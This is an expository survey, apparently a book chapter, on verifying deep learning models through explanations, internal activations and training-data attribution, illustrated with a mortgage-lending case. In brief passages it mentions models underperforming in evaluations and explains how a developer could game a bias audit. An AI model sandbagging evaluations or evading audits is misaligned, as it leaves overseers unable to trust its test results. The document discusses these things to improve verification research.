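# Verifying the Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Models: Data Influence, Internal Decisions and Explanations

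## What it would take to verify that a model is trustworthy

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's outputs fit a large body of data. The resulting program, called a model, can translate a letter, write software or recommend whether a bank should make a loan. Developers understand the training procedure well but know much less about what a particular model has learned from it, so it is hard to tell whether the model deserves people's trust. Verification means checking a stated claim about a model against evidence that could have shown the claim to be false. Researchers look for that evidence in the model's training data, its internal computation and the explanations that accompany its outputs.

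### From data to a decision

A deep learning model consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. The weights are arbitrary at first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers gather and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet, then train the model on them for weeks or months. At each step, a language model takes in a stretch of text and scores every word that might come next. The training procedure compares those scores with the actual next word and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further using examples of good answers and rewards for desirable ones.

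A trained model converts its input into a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer produces the scores that determine the output. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights normally stay fixed. A decision can be a comparison of two scores. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) allowed a language model only two answers to a mortgage application, A for approve and B for deny, and took whichever scored higher.

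Whoever holds a deep learning model's weights can log every multiplication it performs, but the log means nothing to a reader. An old-fashioned credit scorecard might contain the line "refuse if debts exceed 43% of income", and anyone can see from it what will happen to an applicant at 50%. A deep learning model has no such line. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) identifies two obstacles to understanding a model: it has far too many parameters for a person to hold in mind, and a single parameter doesn't stand for anything in particular. Running the model on one application shows what it does with that application, but not what it will do with the next. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the strategies Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

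### Trustworthy in what respect

To verify that a model is trustworthy, one must first specify which properties it should have. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* lists thirteen that people may mean by the word, including reliability, privacy, robustness and fairness, and notes that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. Ordinary program verification shows that a program M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing adds a term D for assumptions about the data, including data the model has not yet seen, so the claim becomes D, M ⊨ P. The guarantee is only as good as these assumptions, because the verifier does not have the unseen data.

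A verifiable claim might be that, for mortgage applicants earning between $40,000 and $150,000, changing only the name reverses the decision in fewer than one case in a thousand. This claim specifies a property, a use and a range of inputs, and a tester could show it to be false. It doesn't cover applicants earning $200,000 or whether the model leaks personal data.

Passing one such check is weak evidence that a model would pass the others. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology and sorted them under six dimensions of trust. Several of the papers found trade-offs between these dimensions. For instance, one way of adapting a model that needs fewer resources than full retraining was nearly as accurate, but in some settings it amplified existing bias. A model can also pass a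 check for the wrong property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "validation" for checking that the specification is right and "verification" for checking that the system works as specified. For example, a bank could verify that its model follows a lending policy that is itself unjust.

### One refusal, three questions

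In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to assess mortgage applications. The model rejects an applicant with a steady income and a middling credit score, and the letter it drafts gives too much debt relative to income as the reason.

Someone who doubts the decision can ask which training data led to it. Suppose the bank had trained the model further on its own old files, and its loan officers had for years turned down people from one district. Would this applicant get the loan if the bank retrained the model without those files?

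Another way to check a model is to identify the computation that produced its decision. If a model gives a loan application a low score for "approve", it may have weighed the applicant's debts against their income, or it may have inferred their district from the postcode and barely used the debts. Telling these apart requires changing the model's activations and observing the effect on the decision.

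The applicant probably cares most about whether the reason in the rejection letter is true, especially where the law entitles her to one. If the letter cites her debt, we can test that reason by checking whether the model would have approved her if she had owed less and everything else had stayed the same.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Biased training data doesn't prove that bias affected a particular decision, and a reason that is true for one applicant may be false for the next. A model's outputs can also look fair while its internals still distinguish between groups. Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched in every financial detail and differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model treated the two groups alike.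 Yet the average difference between the groups' activations grew from layer to layer, and when they added a scaled-up version of that difference back at sensitive layers, nearly all decisions reversed. This worked much less well in the other direction, and a second model showed the opposite pattern.

The smallest dose listed is five times the average difference that the names produce. The experiment therefore shows what someone could make the model do, and is weaker evidence about what the model does with an ordinary application. Still, it shows that checking outputs alone would have missed something.

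### Scores for inputs, training examples and components

Many of the methods for answering these questions produce attributions, which are lists of scores. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds in the same way. Each is a function that assigns scores to the parts of something for one output, f(x), such as the margin by which "approve" beat or lost to "deny" for one applicant x. The three kinds differ in what that something is.

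| Kind | What gets a score | Symbol | Simplest method | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Part i of the input | φᵢ(x) | Blank out the part, run the model again | The postcode |
| Training data attribution | Training example j | ψⱼ(x) | Remove the example, retrain, run the new model | One old refusal from the same district |
| Component attribution | Internal part k | γₖ(x) | Switch off the part, run the model again | One neuron or layer |

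If the margin is −1.2, which means a refusal, and blanking out the postcode raises it to +0.3, then the postcode's score is −1.2 − 0.3 = −1.5, which is more than enough to account for the refusal.

Removing inputs or training examples one at a time gives misleading scores when two of them carry the same information. If the employer's address also reveals the district, blanking out either field alone may change nothing, so both score near zero and the district appears not to matter. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's effect over every possible subset of the other parts, but a form with 20 fields has about a million subsets. For training data, each subset requires another training run. Even removing one example at a time requires retraining the model for each example, so many researchers use influence functions, formulas that estimate the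 effect without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues find that all three kinds of method require heavy computation, give scores that shift with the random seed, and are judged by competing measures of quality, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. They also argue that no kind is enough alone, since input scores may show no problem with a sensitive attribute while some set of neurons encodes a biased pattern. Someone must also turn a score into a claim that can be checked. A score of −1.5 for the postcode becomes checkable once it is used to predict what will happen to other applications. Similarly, a proposed circuit, or a property that a probe finds in the activations, has to yield a prediction about what happens when someone intervenes on the model.

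### Plausible and faithful explanations

The letter gives the applicant a sensible sentence rather than a list of scores, and the risk is that the sentence may be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

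Anthropic's researchers caught the two coming apart in simple arithmetic. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, a Claude model described the method taught in school: add the units, carry the 1. When Anthropic traced the computation, it found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing the last digit. The explanation is a correct way to get 95, and a teacher would accept it, but it isn't how the model got there. (The tracing method has limits of its own. It captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it displays may be an artefact of the tool.)

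*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the loan letter. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, two versions of an application with identical finances, changing only one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection, its written reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the approval, good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither text cited religion as a factor. A single pair could be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The stronger evidence comes from 2,500 applications, in which the minority-religion versions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often. The written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped.

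Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, such as when a judge uses one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not verify a model either, because false explanations can also improve users' results. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve even though every highlight was false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore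 counts usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two, and concludes that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is sufficient for every task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This largely avoids the punctuation problem, because the observer has to predict the model's output rather than the right answer. But an explanation can predict well without identifying what the model uses. If the model uses only income and a district is poor, "Applicants from this district get refused" may still predict its decisions very well. The test therefore has to include cases that separate district from income, such as a rich applicant from the poor district.

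*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reported that researchers had no agreed metric for faithfulness, and they still don't. Schuster and Boge attribute this to a lack of ground truth, since an ordinary model has no independent record of the true explanation to compare with. Agreement between methods is some evidence that they are right, but they may all be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg add that one counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking nearly the whole input space. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method can count as faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

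### Five demands on the evidence

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds scientific research, opens its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, with the statement that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy". The agenda calls for evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure, predict behaviour in real use and stay valid when someone optimises against them. It also calls for research into what evidence would justify relying on a detector and what would refute it. A funder has reason to stress what is missing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is not a call for proposals, also finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

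There is no accepted standard for verifying that a model is trustworthy, so the following chapters judge each kind of evidence by five working criteria. No regulator, standards body or research community has adopted these criteria.

1. Agreement with ground truth: the method has got the right answer in cases where someone knew it independently.
2. Known error rates, for false alarms and for misses.
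3. Coverage: which faults, inputs and uses the check reaches, and whether a clean result supports the claim that a fault is absent.
4. Resistance to gaming by a developer, or a model, that stands to gain from passing.
5. A cost at which outsiders can repeat the check.

The study that found the religion effect is a good case to try them on. Its method uses only the target model's inputs and outputs. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might matter. Software then writes paired versions of many applications, and a statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction. The method also drops any attribute that appears as a justification in the target model's reasoning.

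To test their method on known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases they had chosen. The method found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to keep secret, and correctly set aside all 40 it was told to state openly. This is a respectable result, though a bias written into the instructions may be easier to find than one absorbed in training. The researchers also set the threshold so that the probability of even one false alarm across all the attributes tested stays below 5%, but this only covers false alarms that arise by chance. A rewritten application can differ in more than the intended attribute. An automatic check threw out 42% of the candidate attributes for problems like this, but some flawed ones may have got through.

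The method's main weakness, as its developers acknowledge, is that it cannot find a bias that nobody proposed. It also found an effect of English proficiency in only four of five runs on the same loan model. A clean report therefore means only that none of the proposed attributes had an effect large enough to detect, not that the model is unbiased. Most checks have some form of this problem, because they can confirm the faults they find but cannot rule out others elsewhere.

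The method looks easy to game, at least in theory, because it counts an attribute as openly stated even when the model's reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". A developer could train a model to say that every applicant's religion is irrelevant, and the method would no longer report the bias. A lender could also submit a clean model for audit and change it afterwards. Tripathy and Buckmann produced consistent bias in a 12-billion-parameter model by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. The model itself may also undermine an audit, since experimenters have observed models performing worse in evaluations than in other contexts.

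The method is relatively easy to apply because it requires only the ability to send applications to the model and read the answers. Checking a model's internals requires its weights and often a lot of time. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding one traced computation took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Checks on training data are the hardest for an outsider to repeat, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and companies usually limit what they disclose about the data. The refused applicant could have someone test the reason in her letter with a few hundred altered applications, provided the bank let them query the model. To learn which training files contributed to the refusal, she would need the bank's records and probably the model developer's as well.

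## Retraining experiments: does data attribution predict what removing data does?

Suppose the bank hands over its records, and someone suspects that one old refusal helped cause the new one. The direct test is to remove that file, retrain the model and run the applicant's form through it again. The change in the model's output is the file's leave-one-out effect. Doing this for every file would take too many training runs, so researchers mostly compute scores that should predict the effect, then check the predictions with a limited number of retraining runs.

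### From retraining to a formula

Training searches for the weights θ* that give the lowest average loss over n examples. The loss L(z, θ) is a number for how badly a model with weights θ does on example z. Write θ₋z for the weights that the same training would reach without z. For a query q, such as the applicant's form together with the answer "deny", the leave-one-out effect of z is

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ*)

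A positive value means that the model does worse on the query without z, so z supported the behaviour.

Influence functions are formulas that estimate this number. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to deep learning. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). It replaces removal with a gradual change by giving z an extra weight ε in the training objective. Ordinary training has ε = 0, and ε = −1/n removes z completely.

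1. At the lowest point of the objective the slopes cancel out. The average gradient over all examples, plus ε times the gradient of z, equals zero.
2. If ε changes a little, the weights have to move to keep that sum at zero. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H. Differentiating gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
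3. Removing z takes ε from 0 to −1/n, so the weights shift by roughly (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
4. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted rise in that loss: (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient of the loss on the training example z gives the direction in which z pulled the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move when that pull is removed, which is farther where the loss surface is flat than where it curves sharply. The gradient of the query's loss converts this movement into a change in that loss. The same method works for any other smooth quantity, including the activation of a single neuron or the strength of a concept.

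We can compare the predicted and actual effects of removing data in a model with one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss (θ − x)²/2. The best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the curvature is 1 and there are four data points, so removing the 10 should shift θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 actually gives 2. For a query at 5, the gradient is 4 − 5 = −1, so the predicted rise in loss is (−1 × −6)/4 = 1.5. The actual rise is 4, from 0.5 to 4.5.

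The formula makes two errors here. It treats removing a quarter of the data as an infinitesimal change, which understates the resulting move, and it approximates the query's loss with a straight line although the loss curves upwards. With a million numbers instead of four, both errors would almost vanish for a typical example. Even with four, the formula ranks the single removals correctly.

| Removed | Predicted change in loss at 5 | True change |
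|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.50 | +4.00 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 together | −1.25 (sum of the two) | +0.63 |

The last row is more worrying because even adding up the true single effects gets the sign wrong. Removing the 1 moves the mean to exactly 5, and removing the 2 moves it closer to 5, so either removal alone reduces the loss. Removing both overshoots to 6.5 and increases the loss. This matters because most practical questions are about groups, such as all the files from one district, and the usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores.

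### What deep networks do to the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a neural network until it converges, and its loss surface usually has directions that are flat or curve downwards. The Hessian then has no usable inverse. A common fix, damping, adds a positive number to the curvature in every direction. This is equivalent to penalising the retrained model for moving away from the old weights. In the example above, adding 1 to the curvature would halve the predicted shift to −0.75.

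Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that such fixes make the formula estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect. A poor match with retraining may therefore mean that the formula is a bad approximation, or that it is a good approximation of a different quantity.

The Hessian of a large network is also too big to store, let alone invert. With 100 million weights, it has ten quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three substitutes, all of which use random projections to compress the gradients while roughly preserving the angles between them. Gradient similarity ignores curvature, so a training example scores high if it pushes the weights in the same direction as the query does. TrackStar estimates a curvature-like matrix from the compressed gradients and uses it to make directions shared by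 very many examples count for less.

K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. It assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so it can replace one large matrix per layer with two small ones. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature along each direction. The correction seems to make little difference, since K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 in a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues.

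### Scoring the predictions against retrained models

Datamodels estimate the influence of training examples by retraining models rather than with calculus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how the method's developers retrain many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output on one query from a list of the examples in each subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. Because the retraining takes so much compute, a later method called TRAK treats the trained network as if it were linear in its weights, compresses the gradients and averages the results over a small number of trained models. The survey reports that TRAK's quality is comparable to that of datamodels and that it needs much less compute.

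The standard test of a data attribution method also uses random subsets. Researchers retrain a model on each subset and record its loss on a query. They predict that loss by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 retrained models, each trained on half of the training data.

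In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used one such test on four methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 queries.

| Method | What it works from | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.39 |
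| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TrackStar scales best to large training sets, but it came last. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.18 means that the method correctly identifies the worse of two retrained models about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The score is also limited because it measures how useful individual scores are when added together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different accounts of how examples combine can have exactly the same individual scores, in which case the test cannot tell them apart.

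### Following the training run

MAGIC gets its near-perfect result by treating the weight of each training example as an input to the entire training procedure. It computes the derivative of the final query loss with respect to that weight by working backwards through every update, so unlike methods that start from the final model, it doesn't need training to have reached a minimum of the loss. SOURCE is a less compute-intensive version that divides the training run into a few segments and treats curvature and gradients as constant within each.

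The derivative still gives a straight-line prediction. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got scores near 1 when they dropped 1% of the data, but the predictions were less accurate when they dropped 20%. Both methods also need intermediate copies of the model, so someone who downloads only the final weights can apply these methods to their own fine-tuning, but not to the earlier training.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch, but the method failed over a full run. In a model with 86 million parameters, the running derivative grew by about half a percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth compounded beyond what the computer's number format can hold, and 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.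 With 12 retrained subsets per run, neither is distinguishable from zero.

The scores were much higher over short stretches of training. They ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows in a model with 152 million parameters. When Lee and colleagues extended the window to 400 steps in the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08. They also changed the batch size, so the longer window may not fully explain the drop.

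Part of the error in other trajectory methods arises because their formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers almost always train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps a running memory of past gradients and rescales each weight's step accordingly. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for AdamW and compares both versions with real retraining. In one GPT-2 setting, the AdamW version raised the correlation with retraining results from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error comes mainly from the straight-line approximation, and it grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example. The paper estimates the effect of removing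 an example from one update, which is narrower than the leave-one-out effect of removing it from training as a whole.

### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

An attribution method can predict losses fairly well without identifying where a piece of knowledge came from. A sentence may score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore built an experiment in which they already had a good idea of the right answer.

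They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and divided the training corpus into sentences that have it and a base corpus without it. Then they trained two models from the same initial weights, one on the whole corpus and one on the base corpus alone. If the full model gives "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself" and the other model doesn't, the removed sentences must have made the difference. The experiment tests whether influence functions, applied to the full model, rank those sentences at the top.

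The pairs of models all used GPT-2's design and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides reflexives like "himself", the team tested quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") and words like "anymore" that need a negation. To test facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they used the largest general-corpus model and another pair trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In these tests, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

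Removal worked well for most of the grammar. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on the words that need a negation fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was "there" with quantifiers, which the larger models learned anyway, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences. Facts were much harder to remove. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and the full model got 261 facts right that its twin got wrong. The general corpus had 52 such facts.

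For these attributable cases, the team scored about five million sentences per setting by their influence on the correct version of the query minus their influence on the incorrect one. They then measured precision at 10, which is how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. As a baseline they used BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, without using the model.

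| What the model learned | Best influence method, precision at 10 | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negation | Up to 51% | Equal on questions, worse on negation |
| Reflexives | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

The comparison with BM25 is less informative than it looks, because subtracting one sentence's score from the other's helps BM25 on reflexives and hurts it on facts. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the subtraction leaves BM25 searching for "himself", which is nearly the whole task. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 returns any sentence that mentions France. BM25 did substantially better on facts when the team ranked by the correct sentence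 alone.

Many of the apparent misses for grammar were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may well help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, 66% of the top-ten examples in the Wikipedia model under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames the fragments on a normalisation step that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

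Someone who asks where a model learned that Paris is the capital of France would be disappointed to get sentences that are only about Paris, but the method that returned them wasn't necessarily wrong. Reading about France in general could make a model more likely to answer "France". The filter had also removed many single-entity sentences, each of which precision at 10 counts as a miss. Because the experiment removed both kinds of sentence together, it cannot show which kind the model needed.

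Of the three approximations, K-FAC was best on all four constructions, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was weakest overall. For reflexives and negation, the method needed the incorrect sentence as well as the correct one. The incorrect version would be easy to supply in the loan case, because it is the same form with the other answer. A bigger limitation is that the team trained each model with only one random seed.

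### Redundancy, distractors and the choice of loss

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a four-billion-parameter model made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value. The model could only have learned these functions from the researchers' own documents, so the correct attribution was known. They then varied one property of the training set at a time.

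TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each function had one document, but when each had 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. The same change lowered EK-FAC's score from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the query's format but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 performed well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

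Some of this decline is arguably not a fault. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them can have almost no effect because the others still supply it, as with the two fields on the loan form that both reveal the district. Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would then not rank these documents highly. Someone looking for the source of the fact wants all 50, which is a different task from predicting the effect of removing one.

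Yu and colleagues did find a defect in most methods, however. These methods compute gradients of the standard training loss, which shrink as the model becomes confident. The gradient for a word predicted with probability p carries a factor of 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence keeps a hundredth of its weight. Words that state a well-learned fact are often predicted this confidently, and averaging over a whole document then obscures their contribution. The team switched to a loss without this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

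They also tested the new loss by retraining on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. Gains this large from changing the loss suggest that earlier negative results were partly due to implementation rather than to attribution itself. However, the best number of tokens to keep varies by task, and outside a benchmark there are no known answers to tune it on.

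### Methods that disagree with each other

An auditor who cannot retrain a model might hope to compare several attribution methods and trust what they agree on. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether 12 methods agree. The methods come from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks and used each method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

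Agreement between families was low, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, only word-based and embedding-based methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy.

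Even gradient methods with and without the Hessian had negligible rank correlation with each other, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The pairwise test fits a separate, possibly negative weight for each query, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would pass it. A good result on this test therefore doesn't mean that one method can safely replace another.

None of this shows which method is right, because the study had no retrained models to compare with. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the choice of method is open to abuse. A developer who wants to deny that a copyrighted book or biased file mattered could run all 12 methods and publish the most convenient ranking. Anyone who relies on such a ranking should ask the developer to choose the method in advance.

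### Taking out the data that the scores point to

If attribution works, removing the top-ranked examples should change the behaviour more than removing the same number at random. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that removing the top-ranked examples usually didn't have a larger effect. They fine-tuned an open seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with EK-FAC, probes, activation-based scores and a language model that read every document. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

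Removing data clearly changed only the model's refusal of harmful requests. About 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% did not stop the model from validating feelings. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning elicits them. If so, no subset of the fine-tuning data is responsible, and scores computed only over that data cannot identify the cause.

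To check that their methods could work at all, they mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Risky documents among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
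| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as reader | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC picked out 71% of the bad documents, but removing the documents it picked barely beat random removal. The activation-based score picked out slightly fewer bad documents and did much better. A fairly good ranking can therefore look useless in a removal test, because the bad documents that remain may be enough to teach the behaviour. Risky financial advice is also easy to recognise by reading, so the language model's perfect result may not carry over to data whose influence isn't visible in the text.

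Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got similarly weak results from removing training examples in four models. In one model, they used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most supported refusing harmful requests. Deleting these examples lowered the score on a standard safety test from 0.841 to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806, the opposite of what the ranking predicts. Rewriting the answers in the top-ranked examples to comply with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. The top-ranked examples evidently had a strong effect on the behaviour, but the ranking didn't predict the effect of deleting them, which is what the formula is supposed to estimate.

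In one successful case, Quirke and colleagues took a model whose developers had filtered biological hazards out of its training data, fine-tuned it on biosecurity texts and used MAGIC to score individual tokens. Filtering out the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. The fine-tuning had supplied most of the relevant knowledge, so there were influential tokens in the fine-tuning data for MAGIC to identify.

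Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They briefly train the finished model towards and away from a sentence it has generated, and rank training texts by how much the model's loss on each one changes. Retraining without the top-ranked texts degraded the model more than retraining without those chosen by TrackStar or BM25, but they tested this on only four sentences. Their main measure is how much one more training step on the top-ranked texts changes the sentence's probability. This shows the effect of training on a text again, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

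### Random seeds, groups and scale

Retraining is itself a noisy standard. Two training runs on identical data produce different models if the random seed differs, and the effect of one example can easily be smaller than that difference. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text by how much they helped, and compared the rankings across different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to +0.09, so a block's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another.

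MAGIC's score of 0.98 applies to predictions of what would have happened in one particular training run. For a refused applicant, what would have happened in that run might be the right question, because it produced the model that refused her. But a checker needs the original data order and random choices to test the answer, and the result wouldn't support a general claim that the file biases models.

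Claims about groups of training examples are more reliable. Lee and colleagues deleted one kind of arithmetic material at a time and trained with three seeds for each deletion. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same amount at random. Without code traces, it solved 139. The difference between 0 and 148 is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but the worked examples shared the test's format, so some of the effect may come from layout rather than arithmetic.

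Such results are hard to predict without retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for how the effects of two examples on the query overlap. In six combinations of dataset and model, this tracked the retraining results substantially better than earlier influence methods. *GRASP* (2026) similarly penalizes redundant data, and argues that researchers should judge methods by whether they predict the effect of a whole intervention on the corpus instead of by how they rank single examples. That seems right, because practical questions often concern groups of examples.

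These experiments are all small by current standards. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions. The tests on models with billions of parameters repeat only the fine-tuning stage. Outsiders cannot repeat a leading model's training, so they would need proof that the developer computed the model's attribution scores correctly on the real training data.

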